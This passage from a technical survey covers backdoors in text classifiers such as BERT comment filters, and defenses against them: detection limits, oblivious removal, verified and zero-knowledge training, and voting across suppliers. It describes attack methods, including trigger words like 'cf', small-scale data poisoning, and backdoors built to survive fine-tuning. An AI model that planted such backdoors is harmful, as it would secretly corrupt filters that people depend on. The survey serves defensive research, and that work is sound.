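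With unlimited computing power, the defender can win whenever ε is small enough. The defender has the suspect function label m − 1 random inputs, learns a new function from these labels alone and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's own answer. This works because the random inputs usually don't include a rare exception in f*, so the new function usually doesn't learn it.

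The limit depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign labels in every possible combination. If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The attacker's exceptions therefore have to be much rarer than one input in d for the defense to be reliable. In the proof, m is about 1/(5ε) and the chance of losing is at most 3d/m, plus a voting error that the defender can make as small as desired. For a linear classifier with 768 features, d is 769. Holding the loss to 1% then requires a backdoor that affects no more than about one input in 1.15 million, and the defender learns each new function from some 231,000 inputs.

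A backdoor that affects a whole topic is far outside this range. If 0.5% of comments concern the religious group in the earlier example, the proof allows only about 40 comments per learned function, which is too few to learn anything useful. The game also does not quite describe a trigger such as "cf", because its trigger is a complete input drawn at random from normal traffic, while a real attacker chooses the word and inserts it into their own text.

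Computing time is another limit, because the learning method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and defense is sometimes easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applies to an input before it reaches an answer, because a tree that makes an exception for very few inputs needs many tests to single them out.

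Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 end points and the backdoor affects at most one input in 10¹². Then the trigger's path through either the original or the backdoored tree must contain at least 20 questions. In the original tree, the chance that a random input follows a path that long is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. A defender who raises the alarm at 20 questions therefore gives a false alarm on at most about one in a thousand random inputs, and needs to run the tree only once per input.

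For the class of all programs of moderate size (formally, polynomial-size circuits), efficient defense is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version stores the opposite answer for x* and computes all other answers with a damaged key that reveals nothing about x*. Obfuscation hides this special case. Even when given the entire program and x*, an efficient defender can do barely better than guess. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, because ε is only 2⁻ⁿ.

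This rules out an efficient defense that works for all programs, but the program without a backdoor in the proof is obfuscated and gives random-looking answers, unlike a comment filter. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defense is possible for shallow circuits, which no algorithm can learn efficiently under a standard assumption.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The defender uses the suspect model only as a source of hints and builds the answer so that the attacker's choices cancel out.

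The security definition requires that, for every suspect model with at most a stated error rate, the cleaned model be almost the same as a canonical one that depends only on the true labels and the defender's procedure. Cleaning an honest model and cleaning a backdoored one then give practically the same result. This amounts to a clean-agreement guarantee for arbitrary edits to the weights, with the canonical model as the reference instead of the supplier's original classifier. Smoothing the input cannot provide this guarantee. The defender can check the error rate with a random sample of correctly labeled inputs, so the only remaining assumption is about the true labels.

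Global mitigation produces a new model. It applies to inputs made of n yes-or-no features, and it uses the fact that any function of such features is a weighted sum of parities. Each parity records whether an odd or even number of the features in a particular set are present. The true labels must be close to a function whose nonzero weights in this sum all have size at least τ.

An accurate suspect model must then give noticeable weight to every parity that matters, whatever else the attacker has changed. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds these parities by querying the model. The defender then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labeled data and discards the model. For some functions, this takes far fewer steps than learning from scratch. If a label depends on about log n of the n features, the known general method takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or roughly 10³⁰ for 1,000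 features. With an accurate suspect model to query, the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n.

Local mitigation corrects one answer at a time and suits numerical labels that depend almost linearly on the input. Suppose the true severity of a comment is 2a + 3b + 1, where a and b are features between 0 and 5. The defender knows only that this formula is linear. One comment has a = 4 and b = 1, so its true score is 12, but a backdoor makes the model return 0.

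To score this comment without running the model on it, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, for example (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the model correctly returns 14 and 15. The second point is one and a half times as far from the comment as the first, so the distance between the two points is half the distance from the comment to the first point. The score rises by 1 between the two points, so it must rise by 2 from the comment to the first point. The score at the comment is therefore 14 − 2 = 12.

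The attacker may have corrupted other points too, so the defender repeats this with new lines and takes the median. Each of the two points, taken alone, is a completely random input, so if the model is wrong on 5% of all inputs, at least 90% of the pairs contain no wrong answer. The number of queries does not grow with the number of features.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only near the input in question. An attacker can corrupt that entire neighborhood with no visible loss of overall accuracy, for example by making a filter accept abuse of one religious group. Random points from the whole range of inputs would mostly fall outside the corrupted region.

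The method needs a very accurate model when there are many features, because almost all random points then lie far from the input in question, and small errors in the model's answers grow as the defender extends the line. With n features, the basic method guarantees an error of δ only if the model's typical error is at most δ/(20n). For 768 features and a tolerated error of 0.1, the model's error must be at most about 0.0000065 on most inputs. A refined version, which also uses labeled samples, reduces this growth and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. The method extends to polynomials of degree k by using k + 1 points on the line, but the error can then grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ.

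### Whether text labels have this structure

Sentiment and abuse labels probably do not meet these conditions. The local method needs random inputs whose true labels are related to the label in question by a known rule. In a space of word embeddings, a straight line between two comments passes through points that are not comments. The model would return a number for such a point, but the point has no true label. Abuse labels are also yes-or-no decisions, so even if an underlying severity score were linear, applying a threshold to it would produce a nonlinear function.

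For the global method, one could represent a comment by the words it contains, but the proof assumes that all combinations of features are equally likely, so a typical input would contain half the vocabulary. The weights are also a problem because, for labels of +1 and −1, their squares add up to one. If sentiment depended equally on 1,000 words, no weight could exceed 0.032. The suspect model would then need an error on the order of τ², or about 0.1%, while an untampered BERT classifier gets about 7% of SST-2 sentences wrong.

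More generally, if sentiment were a nearly linear function of known features, a news site could fit that function to its own labeled comments and would not need a stranger's checkpoint. People download BERT because simple functions of the words miss too much, such as how "not" changes the meaning of the rest of a sentence.

The site could have a trusted program paraphrase the comment many times and take the median or majority of the filter's answers. This might disable a trigger word, but the proof for random points on a line would not carry over. The guarantee would require each paraphrase, taken alone, to look like a random comment from the site's normal traffic. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning cannot do that, since an attack on a religious group remains an attack on that group in any wording.

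### Fine-tuning and provable persistence

Fine-tuning is the removal method most people already use, often without intending to remove a backdoor. Unlike the canonical approach, it starts from the attacker's weights and changes only those that affect the training loss. Experiments with RIPPLe and BadEdit showed that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that one can be made to survive any amount of it.

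Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The attacker can build redundancy into a network, much as an error-correcting code does, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Every component of the gradient is then zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, whatever data and loss function the defender uses. The attacker can convert any network to this form without changing its outputs. The conversion adds one layer and increases the network's size by at most a constant factor.

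Most natural versions of the signature check already persist through fine-tuning, so the attacker does not need to stop the whole checkpoint from learning. The defender would soon notice a checkpoint that could not learn anything. The check can stay fixed while the rest of the classifier adapts to the defender's comments, so fine-tuning appears to succeed.

The theorem covers pure gradient descent on the network as delivered. Common training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step regardless of the gradient and could eventually damage the signature check. Someone who fine-tunes BERT also usually adds a new output layer. The check would then have to act on the model's internal representation, as BadPre does, and could no longer force a particular label.

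A backdoor's persistence may also help a defender find it. A defender who has the weights can record which ones have a gradient of exactly zero on every training batch. A large block of such weights would be a good place to look for a signature check, though it wouldn't prove tampering, because untampered networks also contain some inactive units. When Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues published their white-box undetectable backdoors in 2022, it was an open question whether these could be made to survive gradient descent. The question doesn't arise for the collision construction of Bogdanov and colleagues as long as the first layer stays frozen. Fine-tuning that layer too would disturb the near-perfect cancellation that the planted collisions depend on.

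## Verified training and voting across independent suppliers

A defender who can neither detect a backdoor nor be sure of removing it can still limit what the attacker controls. The defender can require evidence of how the supplier produced the checkpoint. If this evidence rules out tampering with the code, the random numbers and the finished weights, the attacker can only alter training data, and certificates against data poisoning become useful again. The defender can also use classifiers from several suppliers, assuming that the attacker compromised only a few of them.

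### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on the file | The holder of a certain key released exactly this file | How the supplier made it |
| Training transcript with spot checks | The weights probably came from the stated data and code | Small additions to the data, small edits to the weights |
| Repetition of the whole training run | The stated code produced these weights from the stated data, if at least one party repeating it is honest | Whether the data were clean |
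| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The same, without an honest party and without revealing the data | Whether the data were clean |

Unlike a checksum, a signature ties the file to a key, so a mirror site cannot swap the file unnoticed if the defender knows which key belongs to the supplier and nobody has stolen it. But a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored checkpoint as easily as a clean one. The other kinds of evidence don't rule out a backdoor either. A supplier who labels thousands of comments containing "cf" as acceptable, and then trains correctly on them, can honestly provide everything in the table.

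### Checking a training transcript

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask the supplier for a transcript containing the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. Their main test uses short-lived memorization. Just after a model trains on a batch of texts, it predicts them better than comparable unseen texts, and the advantage then fades. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the texts that supposedly came just before it. Invented checkpoints fail this test. If the weights jump suspiciously between two checkpoints, the verifier repeats that stretch of training.

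On a 1% sample of the texts, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on other models with up to a billion. In one experiment, the supplier secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one of the 18 stretches of GPT-2's training. The memorization test did not detect the addition, but the weights moved further than usual, and repeating the stretch confirmed that the data had been changed.

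Planting a backdoor can take much less data than the secret code, which came to about 25 million tokens in a stretch of about 490 million. If the 250 documents that backdoored much larger language models averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.05% of one stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights, and they describe their tests as heuristics without a proof.

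### Repeating the training exactly

Repeating the whole training run would reveal any tampering if honest runs always gave identical results, but they usually don't on different graphics processors (GPUs). Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and different GPUs add in different orders. Checks that allow for these differences can also let a dishonest supplier pass off a forged run as honest.

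*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences in results between types of hardware. The supplier calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds them to 32 bits after each layer. When a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the supplier records which way it was rounded, and an auditor rounds it the same way. On three types of GPU, this gave identical weights for the full training of an image network with 23 million parameters and for the fine-tuning of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The records for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per training step.

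The supplier and an auditor who repeats the training both keep hashes of their checkpoints. If the final weights differ, a binary search over the hashes finds the first step where the two runs diverge, and a judge needs to repeat only that step. One honest auditor is enough to expose a supplier whose weights diverge from a correct run.

The recorded rounding choices leave a small gap in the audit. A supplier who knows which GPU the auditor uses can choose how to round wherever their two GPUs would round differently. This happened about 20 times per training step for GPT-2, which allows roughly a million variants of a single step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a supplier could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of their choice, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

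*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids such records by fixing the order of the additions in software, which added about 60% to the running time of a Llama model with a billion parameters. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their answers differ, a referee narrows the dispute down to one training step, then to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication, and recalculates only that operation. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

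Verde suits a news site that rents computing power to train its own filter, because the site specifies the data, the code and the starting weights. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can use Verde only if the supplier publishes all three, and most downloads are of models whose training data is unavailable.

Secure hardware offers a simpler way to verify training. The supplier trains the classifier inside a protected area of the processor, which then issues a signed statement about the code it ran. The defender has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

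### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to training ensembles of decision trees. Its definition of a proof of training requires anyone who produces a valid proof to know a dataset from which the stated training algorithm yields the model, but puts no condition on what that dataset contains.

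Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the three main building blocks:

- A commitment turns a large table of numbers, such as the training data or the weights, into a short fingerprint. The supplier cannot change the table afterwards.
- The sumcheck protocol verifies long sums, and a matrix multiplication consists of such sums. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.
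- A lookup argument handles functions that are awkward to express as sums and products. It proves that every input–output pair the supplier used appears in a public table of correct pairs.

Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) aimed at networks with millions of parameters. A year later, the Kaizen system could prove the training of an image network with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took 15 minutes according to Arun and colleagues, and 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues.

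All the proofs of training for language models that Xia and colleagues list are for LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves most weights frozen. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step with a single training text took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the shortest of these times, three passes through the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, one sentence at a time, would take 29 days, or 67 if the supplier had to repeat the commitments for every sentence. The proof also does not cover how the frozen weights were produced, so a backdoor in the original checkpoint would not invalidate it.

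In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report a much faster 17 to 31 seconds per step and combine the proofs of all steps into one certificate that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. But Xia and colleagues found no model size for these figures, so they are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

Some proofs that need less computation leave out the training. The system in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) certifies only how well a finished checkpoint performs, although it is called a proof of training. The supplier commits to the weights, an auditor then picks test texts, and the supplier proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Committing first stops the supplier from tuning the model to the test, but the proof does not reveal a backdoor unless the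 auditor happens to include the trigger.

Committing to the training data can still help auditors check whether the data were clean. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the supplier first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request any calculation on the weights or the data, with a proof that the result is correct. An auditor who suspects that "cf" is a trigger could ask how many training texts contain it and how they are labeled. As with a scanner, though, the auditor has to know what to look for.

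### Verifying the random numbers

Correct code and clean data are not enough, because a supplier can plant some backdoors through the random numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers produce them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

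A proof of training doesn't automatically cover how the initial weights and other random values were chosen. VeriLoRA's protocol takes the initial values of the new weights as an input and proves only the calculations that follow. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from a hash of the entire dataset and a 32-bit number that the supplier chooses. The supplier can try about four billion seeds, but each one determines all the random numbers, so the supplier has no practical way to build a secret pattern into them.

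Goldwasser and colleagues see a harder problem when the supplier provides expertise as well as computing power. A client who doesn't know how to train the model cannot specify the code that the supplier should prove it ran.

### Combining a verified run with a poisoning certificate

Suppose a supplier splits a public text collection into shards, trains a separate language model on each and proves every run, including the random numbers. If outsiders inserted at most k documents into the collection, at most k of the checkpoints differ from those the clean collection would have produced. The defender fine-tunes each checkpoint separately on clean comments, with fixed seeds, and lets the resulting classifiers vote. At most k votes can differ, so a lead of 2k + 1 guarantees clean agreement, as in DPA. If outsiders may also have inserted j comments into the defender's own data, and the defender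 uses each comment for only one classifier, the required lead becomes

2(k + j) + 1

The certificate covers both threats because the supplier cannot edit the weights and the vote withstands the poisoned documents. It holds only if someone other than the supplier fixed the collection in advance, for example by publishing its hash. A supplier who assembles the data can poison every shard, so no limit on k would be credible.

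If every model's random seed depended on a hash of the whole collection, a single inserted document would change every seed and therefore every checkpoint, and the counting argument would fail. Computing each seed from the model's own shard avoids this, as does drawing all the seeds publicly beforehand.

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which used 8.8 billion tokens, gives an idea of the computation needed, because the model is about the size of the smaller BERT. The fastest prover for GPT-2 in Xia and colleagues' table needs about 0.3 seconds per token on one server. At that rate, proving only the forward passes, in which the model computes its predictions, would take about 84 years, or a month on a thousand servers. Proving the weight updates would add to this. Repeating the run with two providers would take only about 3.2 times as much computation as ordinary training, at Verde's overhead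 of 60%, but one of the two must be honest.

The poisoning certificate is the greater obstacle. DPA needs 501 shards to tolerate 250 inserted documents, so each model would train on fewer than 18 million tokens, far too few for a useful language model. Giving every model the original 8.8 billion tokens would take 4.4 trillion tokens and 501 times the computation. The defender would also have to fine-tune all 501 models and run them on every comment.

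Certificates based on differential privacy need no shards, but the supplier must prove that it limited each sample's influence and added the required noise. VeriDP produces these proofs for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters, a tenth of BERT's, at 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per sample. The certificates still require many trained models.

### Letting suppliers vote

The counting argument works just as well with suppliers in place of shards. Suppose a news site obtains n classifiers from n suppliers, and an attacker has tampered with at most t of them. The reference is the vote of the n classifiers that the suppliers would have delivered without the attacker. At most t votes differ from this reference, so the winning label is the same if it leads the runner-up by more than 2t votes:

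V₁ − V₂ > 2t

If classifiers from seven suppliers vote 6 to 1 for "abusive", the lead is five, and the result tolerates two tampered classifiers. In the worst case, both voted "abusive" only because of the attacker, and the untampered vote would have been 4 to 3 for the same label. If three had been tampered with, the untampered vote could have been 3 to 4, which would change the result. A unanimous vote of seven tolerates at most three tampered classifiers.

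This is a clean-agreement guarantee that holds for any edit to the weights, however large or well hidden. If two of the seven filters have been altered to accept all abuse aimed at one religious group, a 6-to-1 vote on such a comment still gives the label that the untampered filters would have given. Voting over word groups cannot guarantee this, because all the groups start from the same checkpoint. The site can also fine-tune the classifiers if it trains each one separately. Training one classifier on another's answers could spread a backdoor.

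The guarantee compares two votes on the same text, so it doesn't prove that inserted words have no effect. Random deletion can add this. The site replaces each classifier with its smoothed version and checks which of them have a stability certificate for the comment. If u of them have none, the label is the one that the untampered smoothed classifiers would have given the comment before the attacker inserted words, provided that

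V₁ − V₂ > 2(t + u)

If t classifiers have been tampered with and u certificates are missing, tampering can change at most t votes and the inserted words at most u more. With seven suppliers, a unanimous vote and one missing certificate, the result holds even if two classifiers have been tampered with. This combines stability with clean agreement, which is also the goal of Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing. The method requires running seven classifiers on thousands of copies of each comment, and the error probabilities of the seven certificates add up.

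An attacker can still prevent certificates. If two of seven classifiers have a backdoor triggered by "cf" and the other five correctly vote "abusive", the comment gets the right label by 5 to 2. But a lead of three is too small to certify the label against two tampered classifiers. To certify it when all t tampered classifiers vote against the rest, the site needs more than 4t suppliers, which means at least nine for t = 2.

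Ordinary errors also reduce the lead. If seven untampered classifiers were each right on 93% of film-review sentences, about BERT's accuracy on SST-2, and their errors were independent, at least six would be right on 92% of the sentences. Real classifiers' errors are not independent, because they tend to fail on the same difficult sentences. In the worst case, where exactly two classifiers are wrong whenever any are, at least six would still be right on 75.5% of the sentences.

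### Whether the suppliers are independent

The proof requires that the attacker affected at most t classifiers, not that the classifiers' errors are independent. Using classifiers from seven companies does not guarantee that limit. If all seven fine-tuned the same BERT checkpoint, one edit to that checkpoint can affect every vote. This is a realistic concern because many models on Hugging Face descend from a few popular ones.

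The defender should count separate origins, not classifiers. Suppose four of seven classifiers come from one checkpoint and the other three have separate origins. An attacker who tampered with the shared checkpoint controls four votes, so the winning label would need a lead of more than eight, which is impossible with seven votes. If the defender keeps only one classifier from each origin, four votes remain, and tampering with one origin cannot change a unanimous result.

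Classifiers with separate origins can still share other things:

- **Training data.** Language models often learn from the same public websites, so a few hundred planted documents could reach all of them.
- **Tokenizers.** A tokenizer is the component that splits a text into pieces before the model reads it. If all the classifiers use the same tampered copy, it can change what every one of them receives.
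- **Hosting.** An intruder on the platform that distributes the files could replace all seven. Checking each supplier's signature prevents this, provided the supplier keeps its signing key off the platform.
- **The defender's own data.** Poisoned comments used to fine-tune all seven classifiers affect every vote.

None of this is visible in the votes, and suppliers may not document where their weights or data came from, so the number t is an assumption about the suppliers. Verified training could support that assumption, because a proof that a model was trained from random weights rules out a hidden ancestor model.

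Model merging also combines several models, but it averages their weights into one network instead of counting votes. Averaging can weaken a backdoor that only one of the models has, but it remains an empirical defense because it does not limit the attacker's influence. If seven models are averaged, an attacker who controls one can make its weight change seven times as large, and the average will contain the full change. Merging also works best with models that share an ancestor, since unrelated networks arrange their neurons differently, and one attacker could have backdoored all of those models through that ancestor.

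### Consensus sampling

Voting needs a short list of labels, while two language models rarely write the same paragraph. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to generated output by comparing probabilities. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output.
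2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

An output is unlikely to be accepted if only a few models assign it a high probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability among the s safest models. This holds for every definition of "unsafe", so users don't have to specify one. To defeat this guarantee, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models.

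The drawback is that the algorithm may abstain. Suppose two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, where 1 would mean they assign identical probabilities to every output. The algorithm then abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, where R is the number of rounds. Bringing this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 22 times that of the safe models. For long texts, even harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm almost always abstains.

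Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on artificial data and images, not on text. In the image test, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture containing the number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%, and Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check.

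The overlap problem largely disappears for a classifier, whose outputs are labels. Suppose each of the seven filters gives its chosen label a probability of 1, and s = 5. The algorithm can then return only labels with at least three votes, so at least one safe filter must have chosen the label. If the vote is 6 to 1 for "abusive", it returns "abusive" or abstains. If the vote is 4 to 3, it may return either label, whereas the supplier vote would not certify the result because it fails the margin condition with t = 2. Consensus sampling therefore gives a weaker guarantee here than the supplier vote, and is mainly useful for generated text.

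*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that abstains less often. After R rejections, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. The risk bound that Kalai and colleagues proved does not cover these extra outputs, so the variant needs a separate proof.
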